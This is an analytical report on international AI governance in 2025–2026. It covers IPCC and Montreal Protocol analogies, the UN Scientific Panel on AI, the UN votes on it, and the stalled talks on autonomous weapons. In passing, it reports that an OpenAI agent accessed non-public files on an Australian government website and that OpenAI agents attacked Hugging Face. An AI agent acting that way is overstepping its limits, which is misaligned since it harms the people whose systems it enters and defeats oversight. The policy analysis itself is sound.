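Governments chose a different arrangement to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Delegates signed it that September, before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Research flights that would provide the decisive evidence were still under way, so governments committed to a moderate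 measure, a 50% cut in CFCs, and to a schedule for reviewing it.

Under Article 6 of the Protocol, the parties must reassess their controls at least every four years, on the basis of reports from panels of experts. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, a second the environmental effects and a third technology and economics. Governments do not approve these reports line by line, but they do decide how to respond to them. Article 2 gives the parties the unusual power to "adjust" the limits on chemicals already covered, by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

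The parties have used this power repeatedly. In 1990, after the panels' first reports, they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The case that scientific reports led to these decisions is stronger than in any of the climate examples, because the scientists reported to people who could change a binding limit and had a deadline for considering whether to do so. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

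Few proposals for AI use the Montreal model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists the ozone science panel among possible models for an AI body, but only for its role in building scientific consensus. The adjustment procedure may be more useful. If states agreed to test all AI models above some threshold, they would probably need to change the threshold faster than 190 parliaments could ratify amendments. But there is no global AI treaty for a panel to help adjust.

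### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Why did governments accept the ozone reports without approving them, when the IPCC's authors have to defend every line? A widely used test comes from *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), in which David Cash and colleagues compared attempts to bring science into environmental policy. They found that people are more likely to act on an assessment if they see it as having three qualities:

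- **Credibility:** the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound.
- **Salience:** the assessment answers questions that decision-makers have, at a time when they can use the answers.
- **Legitimacy:** the authors worked fairly and took account of people with different interests and values.

Efforts to increase one quality often reduce another. In the argument over the IPCC's calendar, for example, giving scientists from poorer countries more time would make the next reports more legitimate, but the reports would be less salient if they missed the 2028 review. Line-by-line approval similarly makes reports more legitimate to governments but somewhat less credible to people who suspect political editing.

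The ozone panels could do without government approval because the treaty gave their reports much of the legitimacy and salience they needed. The parties had agreed to the reviews in advance, and they had a decision on the limits pending when each report arrived. The IPCC had no such treaty in 1988, when it was unclear whether governments would even accept a common description of the problem. AI governance today is closer to the IPCC's situation in 1988, which seems to favour the IPCC model. However, the IPCC also benefited from some features of climate science that AI research may lack.

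### Does the comparison hold for AI?

#### Speed

The IPCC can take six years to produce a report because the climate changes slowly and most of the old findings stay true. An AI panel that reported in 2020 on the same schedule would not have covered ChatGPT or the rise of AI agents until its next report in 2026. Even at the slower doubling rate that the Scientific Panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

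Working faster means less checking. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* allows eight weeks for expert review alone, with a minimum of six. The Scientific Panel wrote its whole Preliminary Report in under four months. The analogy fails on this point, as nearly everyone who has written about an IPCC for AI recognises. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have managed.

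#### Evidence held by companies

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* points out that the IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research, while an AI assessment has to involve industry. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add that much of the latest data on advanced systems' capabilities is proprietary, and that companies' legal and commercial interests could influence what they share. They also note that important AI research is often published without peer review, the check the IPCC relies on most.

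The ozone case suggests that this problem is manageable. The panel on technology and economics included experts from the companies that made and used the chemicals, because they knew best which substitutes worked. But those companies knew that binding limits were coming and stood to gain from helping to find alternatives. An AI company that tells a panel about a dangerous flaw in its model has less to gain and may face lawsuits. A panel is free to judge published evidence, but only governments can require companies to disclose the rest.

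#### A shared measure

Climate negotiators can argue about 1.5 °C because everyone accepts temperature as the measure of warming, but AI has no equivalent measure. Tests cover particular skills, and models reach top scores on them within a few years. Computing power measures what developers put into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Pouget and colleagues judge that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

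The difference is smaller than it looks. The 1992 convention contained no temperature goal, and governments did not agree on 2 °C until around 2010, after they had negotiated two treaties. The choice of a limit was never purely scientific, as the island states showed in Paris. An AI agreement could start with conduct that officials can check, such as whether a developer let outsiders test a model, but it would be harder to tell ten years later whether the agreement had made anyone safer.

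#### Agreement among experts

By 1990, scientists had understood for nearly a century why carbon dioxide traps heat, and the open questions were mostly how much warming to expect and how soon. AI researchers disagree about more basic matters, including whether current methods could produce a system that escapes human control. Velasco and colleagues use Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, in which a field begins with many rival theories and no agreed ground rules. They say there is not yet a scientific consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have.

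This objection is weaker than the ones about speed and access. The IPCC's first report warned of a human effect on the climate while stating openly that the effect could not yet be detected. Experts who disagree can still say which claims rest on strong evidence and which on a few laboratory experiments. However, the difficulty is greater for AI in one respect. Climate scientists project the future with models based on known physics, and can test them against past temperatures. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system more capable than today's would behave, so a panel's statement about loss of control will depend more heavily on its members' judgement.

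### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

The idea spread in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a subject for heads of government. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a global AI observatory and named the IPCC as the existing model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that would assess topics including dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation on innovation. In October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Mustafa Suleyman's *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) brought the comparison into the press.

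Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar et al., 2023) described what such a body might look like. Suleyman ran an AI company at the time, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their panel would cover only safety and security, have no regulatory powers, and protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be willing to share detailed information. It would also be free from political interference. The proposal therefore used the IPCC's name and prestige but left out governments, whose involvement distinguishes the IPCC from other scientific reviews.

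Hadrien Pouget criticized this omission in *The Science of AI Is Too Important*, arguing that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". In 2024, he, Dennis and others proposed two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved as in the IPCC, while independent scientists outside the UN would write a fast annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. They also acknowledged that the IPCC model might be too ambitious, since later bodies similar to it had not been as influential.

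While diplomats were negotiating the Scientific Panel's mandate, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. A single government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council. This would have prevented the kind of obstruction the IPCC suffers from, because a few states could not have blocked a report. However, two-thirds of the council could still have rewritten a finding they disliked.

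*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggested that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, host the assessment instead. Researchers would take a report from NeurIPS seriously, but most governments have no part in the conference, and AI companies are prominent there. In Cash and colleagues' terms, such a report would probably be more credible but less legitimate.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, rejected the whole idea, objecting that governments can stack the IPCC's author teams and that scientists come under pressure to conform. The second objection deserves some weight for AI, where today's minority view could well turn out to be right. A panel can reduce the risk of losing that view by publishing dissent, which is easier if governments do not have to approve a single agreed text.

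### How the Scientific Panel departs from the model

Governments adopted neither of these compromises. Oweke, who represented the G77 in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The G77 wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm.

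| | IPCC | Ozone panels | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on the main text | Governments and authors together | Experts | Experts |
| Interval between main reports | Five to seven years | At most four years | One year |
| Who sets the working rules | Member governments | Parties to the treaty | The Panel itself |
| Treaty that the reports serve | The 1992 climate convention and its later agreements | The Montreal Protocol | None |

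Oweke sees a particular difficulty in the Panel's working rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write the procedures and apply them. The IPCC keeps revising its own procedures even after decades of practice. Its governments adopted the current ones in 1999 and had amended them seven times by October 2013, according to the IPCC (2018).

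In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) think the Panel has not yet shown that it is independent. The Panel's report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but doesn't give amounts or conditions. The Panel also criticises companies for testing themselves, yet uses evidence from those companies and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and its internal disagreements, and to adopt calibrated language like the IPCC's. The Panel could do most of this without asking any government.

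Funding problems are harder to fix. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, and the departure of its largest funder shows the risk. A UN committee on the effects of radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955, has more stable funding from the UN's regular budget, and Velasco and colleagues partly credit this for its long-standing authority.

The division of labour that Pouget and colleagues recommended has only partly come about. The International AI Safety Report is close to the fast annual report by scientists that they wanted, and its second edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Panel's broader work. The Panel covers the broad subject they wanted the UN to cover, but it also reports every year and without governments' approval, so there is still no slow report that governments approve.

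The common understandings that governments are due to negotiate in New York in May 2027 could partly fill that gap. If governments accept a finding there, it will be as hard for them to disown as a line in an IPCC summary. The procedure has one advantage over the IPCC's because the scientists publish first. Delegates who want a weaker sentence about loss of control can keep the stronger one out of the common understandings but cannot remove it from the Panel's report.

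## Why states disagree about the UN's role in AI

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. In November its Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel, but only by 79 votes to 57. Fifty-five governments that had not opposed the Panel in February voted against the November text, though their reported objections were not about the Panel's work.

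Governments at the UN disagree about whether AI needs international rules, whether the UN should make them, and who should get access to the technology and at whose expense. A government could want strict international tests for advanced models but prefer to negotiate them among the few countries that build such models. Another could want the UN to be in charge of all AI issues because the UN is unlikely to agree on anything strict. Delegates can only vote yes, vote no or abstain, so a single vote has to cover rules, venue and access.

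### The vote on the Panel's members

When the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, the United States let the resolution pass without a vote, although it was willing to stand alone on another text at the same meeting. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States cast the only vote against that text, which concerned cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. But on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 names for the Panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the official count as 117 in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote.

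The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that she also said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that she criticised the selection of the Panel's members as opaque.

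The point about authority does not fit the Panel very well, since the Panel has no authority. The American government may have been thinking of what could come later. Governments set up the climate treaty negotiations within months of the IPCC's first report, so a government that opposes global rules on AI has some reason to object at the first step.

The worry about political influence also has some basis. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said the expert manages a leading state-owned bank and has close links to other Russian institutions. However, one member in 40 can hardly control the findings, and two of the members are American.

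The 117 states in favour wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's request was mainly about access, while Britain's was mainly about scientific credibility. The Assembly was voting only on a list of names, so it did not have to weigh these requests against each other.

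### The Security Council meeting of September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a ministerial meeting on AI on the 23rd, during the Assembly's busiest week. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's General Debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but had never focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France also had to explain why AI was a matter of peace and security, and argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

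The four guest speakers were Yoshua Bengio, for the Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems for advanced models.

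Companies have an interest in such standards, which may burden their smaller competitors more than them. But the executives asked for some of the same things as Bengio, who does not sell AI models. Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express).

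#### The American answer

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both international rules and a UN role in making them. He said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structures" and that dialogue at the UN must not "drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

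Kratsios accepted oversight by national governments. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he pointed to his government's work with leading developers on testing new models, and said that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should "do the same for your people". That week, the United States was also discussing a channel for AI incidents with China, so it is open to some international cooperation.

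The best argument for this position is that voters can remove a legislator who regulates badly but not a UN body. The argument works as long as the harm stays in the country that made the rules. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australian voters have no say in how American law treats a company's tests in California. Kratsios's approach leaves them dependent on American regulators, the company's care and Australia's own defences.

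Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." That would normally be a reason to want a scientific panel, but his government had voted against this one seven months earlier.

#### China, Russia and the Europeans

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but much of his speech was about access. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly and of pressing other countries to use their technology instead of China's. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

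Clément Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, gave the Council an example that supported China's case. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The example shows that access can be a security issue even for a company in a rich country, but it does not settle whether open access makes the world safer, since fewer restrictions could also help an attacker.

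Russia's position was the least expected, given what it would propose in November. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy representative put human control of AI first, but said that each state should set its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. On the need for common rules, Russia was closer to the United States than to France, whose foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN.

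Britain also wanted common rules but was less definite about where to make them. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" in his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026). He named one forum, the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

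The meeting was a briefing, so nobody had to turn a speech into a vote.

### A vote against a text in support of the Panel

Two months later Russia brought a draft to the Second Committee, titled roughly "Support for the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance" in English. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The 13-paragraph draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and the need to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Russia itself emphasised other parts. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, focuses on opposition to a monopoly on AI by a few countries and corporations, and on wider access for developing countries.

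Reports agree on 79 votes in favour and 57 against but differ on the abstentions. Russian outlets citing the news agency TASS give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is plausible because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a text on trade, so somebody may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

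The committee must have voted on 24 November, the date that Russia's UN mission gives in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The UN's press release is dated 25 November, but EconoTimes published its article about the vote at about five o'clock that morning, New York time.

In November only the committee had approved the text, and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. But Vedomosti's headline, *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), suggests the Assembly had already adopted it.

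Delegates gave these reasons, according to EconoTimes:

| Delegation | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules |
| Mexico | For | It supported the text but called for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue |
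| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries have no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Its objections are mainly procedural |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote shows that the text lacks consensus |
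| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally |

None of these delegations is on record as saying that AI is safe enough or that the Panel exaggerated the dangers. Even the American objection was narrower than in February, when the United States denied that the UN was competent to deal with the subject.

#### What the procedural objections were about

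Procedural objections at the UN often reflect real concerns. Diplomats like to build new texts from wording that states have already accepted, because a government can't easily reject a sentence it approved a year earlier. A sponsor who gets a sentence accepted in November 2026 can quote it when governments negotiate their common understandings in May 2027, and again at the review of the Global Digital Compact. The EU's complaint makes sense if the EU saw the Russian draft as an attempt to write part of the outcome early.

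Governments also disagree about what a UN role in AI would involve, so two that praise it may want different kinds of meeting. When the Assembly created the Global Dialogue, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Russia wants the discussion to be between governments.

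The sponsor probably mattered as well. Russia had distanced itself from the Compact that led to the Panel and the Dialogue, but it was now offering to support both, with Belarus and North Korea among its partners. Some of the text was acceptable to Western governments. The sentence on human rights, as Kommersant quotes it, is nearly the same as one in the American resolution of March 2024, which the whole Assembly had accepted.

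The opposition was unusual. In November 2025, the same committee voted on a resolution about digital technology and development, and only Argentina and the United States voted against it, with Israel abstaining (United Nations, 2025). European governments do not routinely oppose texts of this kind, so something about the Russian draft must have led them to oppose it. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the opposition was due to the draft's timing and how much to its sponsor. Some of the 57 would probably have voted yes if the same 13 paragraphs had come from Costa Rica and Spain, who had led the negotiations on the Panel in 2025.

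Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries that were using tricks to put off important decisions. The vote count does not support his claim. 57 delegations voted against the text and at least 42 abstained, so at least 99 declined to support it, more than voted for it. The text passed because the Assembly and its committees ignore abstentions when they calculate a majority.

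### Access, money and China's programme

Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the countries that voted yes, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Most of the support evidently came from developing countries, but they did not vote as a bloc, since at least 55 of the G77's 134 members did not vote yes.

When the Panel was created in August 2025, Iraq said on behalf of the G77 and China that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that this should not be taken as a compromise on its core priorities, notably capacity-building and meaningful participation. In February 2026 Uruguay repeated the demand for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Both statements are about sharing in the benefits of AI and in decisions about it, and a government can support both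 without taking a position on how companies should test their models.

Zambia's abstention shows how practical the problem is. A government needs people who understand the subject and money to send them to New York for a two-day negotiation. It also needs those people in the months beforehand, when diplomats do most of the drafting. If a poor country's delegates cannot afford to attend, the common understandings of 2027 will still be presented as the view of all 193 members.

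China has built much of its policy around this gap. At the end of 2024, a few months after China's resolution on capacity-building, China and Zambia launched a group of states at the UN to promote the same cause. Two years later, Zambia abstained on a text that China supported, which suggests that belonging to such a group does not decide a country's vote.

China has also proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Fu Cong gave the Security Council a similar warning a year later. The organization was still a proposal when President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. An organization that trains officials and shares open models could start work with a few willing members. But it would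 need a treaty to impose safety duties on them, and it would have no authority over the United States unless the United States joined.

China says it wants the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance. A body in Shanghai need not conflict with that, but it would give China much more influence over the agenda and the staff than its one vote among 193 in the General Assembly does. Other governments also prefer to work where they have an advantage. France brought AI to the Security Council during the month it held the presidency, Britain wants to discuss it in the G20 in the year it holds the chair, and Russia wrote the draft it asked others to support. These governments may all sincerely want international cooperation, but they also know that whoever hosts a negotiation or writes the first draft has more say over the result.

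Wider access can also conflict with safety rules. Developing countries would gain independence from foreign suppliers if more companies published their models openly, as Fu Cong asked. But a safety rule might require developers to keep the most dangerous models on their own servers, which would keep poorer countries dependent on American and Chinese companies for longer. Those countries would have good reason to want something in return, such as guaranteed access on fair terms. The Second Committee's vote did not cover such a bargain.

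### What the votes say about support for safety rules

Neither the February nor the November text would have required anyone to test a model, report an incident or limit the use of AI, so the number of yes votes does not show how many governments support safety rules. North Korea sponsored the November text, for example, while the EU opposed it despite having the most detailed binding AI law of any party to the dispute.

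The explanations of vote are more informative than the votes, because governments with similar concerns voted differently. Mexico and the EU both seem to have worried that the draft could interfere with arrangements the Assembly had already made, but Mexico voted for it and the EU voted against it. Cuba and Zambia were both concerned about the place of developing countries, but one voted yes and the other abstained.

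An American vote against a Russian draft in the Second Committee is weak evidence of US views on AI, because the United States opposes so much there. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States voted against several unrelated development texts in the same week. It also refused to support the text on sand and dust storms, objecting that it referred to meetings in Tehran. Kratsios's speech and the February statement are much better evidence, and they show a considered objection to any global authority over AI.

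In February, only one other government joined the United States in voting against a UN scientific assessment of AI, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted for it. This is fairly strong evidence that most governments, including China's and Russia's, accept such an assessment or at least see no point in opposing it. In November, a draft that went only a little further split the Panel's supporters, and 56 other governments sided with the United States. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue need agreement from governments on both sides of that vote, and a text on the UN's role in general may be one of the harder things to agree on.

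A vote on one of the concrete proposals from the Security Council meeting would be a better test, because even a no vote would be a vote on safety. If a group of states proposed a common definition of an AI incident and asked every government to report serious ones, the United States would have to decide whether this was a useful exchange of practices or a step towards global governance. Russia would have to decide whether reporting failures is one of the controls it wants to keep national. Countries such as Zambia could say what help they would need to take part.

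## The attempt at a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, which makes these talks the UN's longest test of whether diplomacy on AI can produce binding law. So far they have not produced a treaty. In November 2026, about 100 governments wanted binding rules, but Russia would not agree even to the word "negotiate".

### What the rules would cover

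An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. For example, soldiers might launch a drone that circles over a valley for six hours and attacks any tank it detects. They would know that it attacks tanks, but perhaps not which ones it will hit, where or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote operator makes the targeting decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

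International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The dispute is about whether states need further rules.

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict all others. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report growing support for this structure but continuing disagreement about which weapons to prohibit. The UN's expert group on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, set out a version in its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025). Under the draft, armies may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For weapons that remain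 legal, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement. The soldiers in the example might have to restrict their drone to one hour and to a part of the valley without civilians.

The draft's prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommends going further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Under such a ban, a drone that targets tanks could remain legal, but one that targets soldiers would be illegal even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

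Russia's delegate argued against new rules in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with humanitarian law. The last point is plausible for some weapons, since a drone that hits the right tank may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage, but a two-tier treaty could still allow that drone. Austria's delegate replied, in effect, that if each country interprets the existing rules for itself, the law will mean different things in different armies.

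### A forum with a veto and a forum with votes

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the treaty to cover particular weapons. They have agreed on five, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but none since 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up an expert group, which despite its name consists of government delegations. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

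Governments also discuss autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, where a majority can approve a text. Austria and other states have sponsored a resolution there every year since 2023. The table gives the committee votes because the full Assembly normally votes on these texts in December.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
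| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's draft, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument under the Convention | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The requests became more ambitious without losing many votes, but they lost the important support of the United States, which voted for the first two texts and against the next two. On 29 October 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

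The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be nonbinding. France and Germany, for example, joined 40 other states in 2025 in calling for negotiations without specifying the legal form. In November 2026 both preferred a nonbinding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. The resolution also sent the question back to the parties to the Convention, a forum where Russia has a veto.

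Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a treaty much sooner. In 2023 he and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude negotiations by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, was saying states would realistically miss the deadline.

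### What consensus did to the text

The expert group finished its report on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version still describes the weapons, requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, which removed references to the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability and explainability.

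These cuts matter because engineers make many of the relevant decisions long before a war. If a manufacturer trains a drone on poor images of civilian vehicles, the officer who launches it may have no way to notice or correct the problem.

Some delegations also accepted the report's wording but disagreed with others about what it meant. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey's delegate said that "must" referred only to obligations that each state already had, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria's delegate considered the report a basis for negotiating one.

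The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which could give the expert group a new mandate. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. The dispute took so much time that the conference never reviewed how states were carrying out the Convention.

Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, followed how the proposed mandate changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026):

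1. In October Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon the text on the screen was about a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain.
3. During the night this became an instrument with binding and nonbinding parts.
4. At about 2 a.m. delegates considered a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
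5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold reports that Russia demanded the last change. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, conference president Julien Thöni said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States also opposed binding rules, but diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said its delegates had sought a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks. The United States therefore probably helped to remove the promise of a treaty, and Russia probably removed the reference to negotiations.

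The parties agreed to work on new rules over the next two years and are supposed to finish in 2028, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. 72news.ru, citing the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, wrongly reported that the UN had put off its discussion until 2028. The parties did postpone the decision on whether the rules will be binding. The expert group will make a recommendation on that, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

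Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. She is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, since the group may now develop an instrument instead of only listing its elements. But every later step also needs consensus, and no government has to change its position before 2028.

### What states gain and lose by voting

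Russia would not be bound by a protocol unless it joined. Its most likely reason for blocking one is that a treaty would affect it anyway. If 100 states outlawed a weapon, its users would face more criticism, and manufacturers might lose buyers and suppliers. Russia also told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, which makes sense for a government with a veto in this one.

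Supporters of consensus argue, reasonably, that a treaty on weapons does little good if the countries that have the weapons reject it, and that a veto forces negotiators to find terms those countries can accept. The ban on blinding lasers shows that this can work, at least for a weapon that few armies badly wanted. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described the difficulty in 2026 by saying that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority", according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

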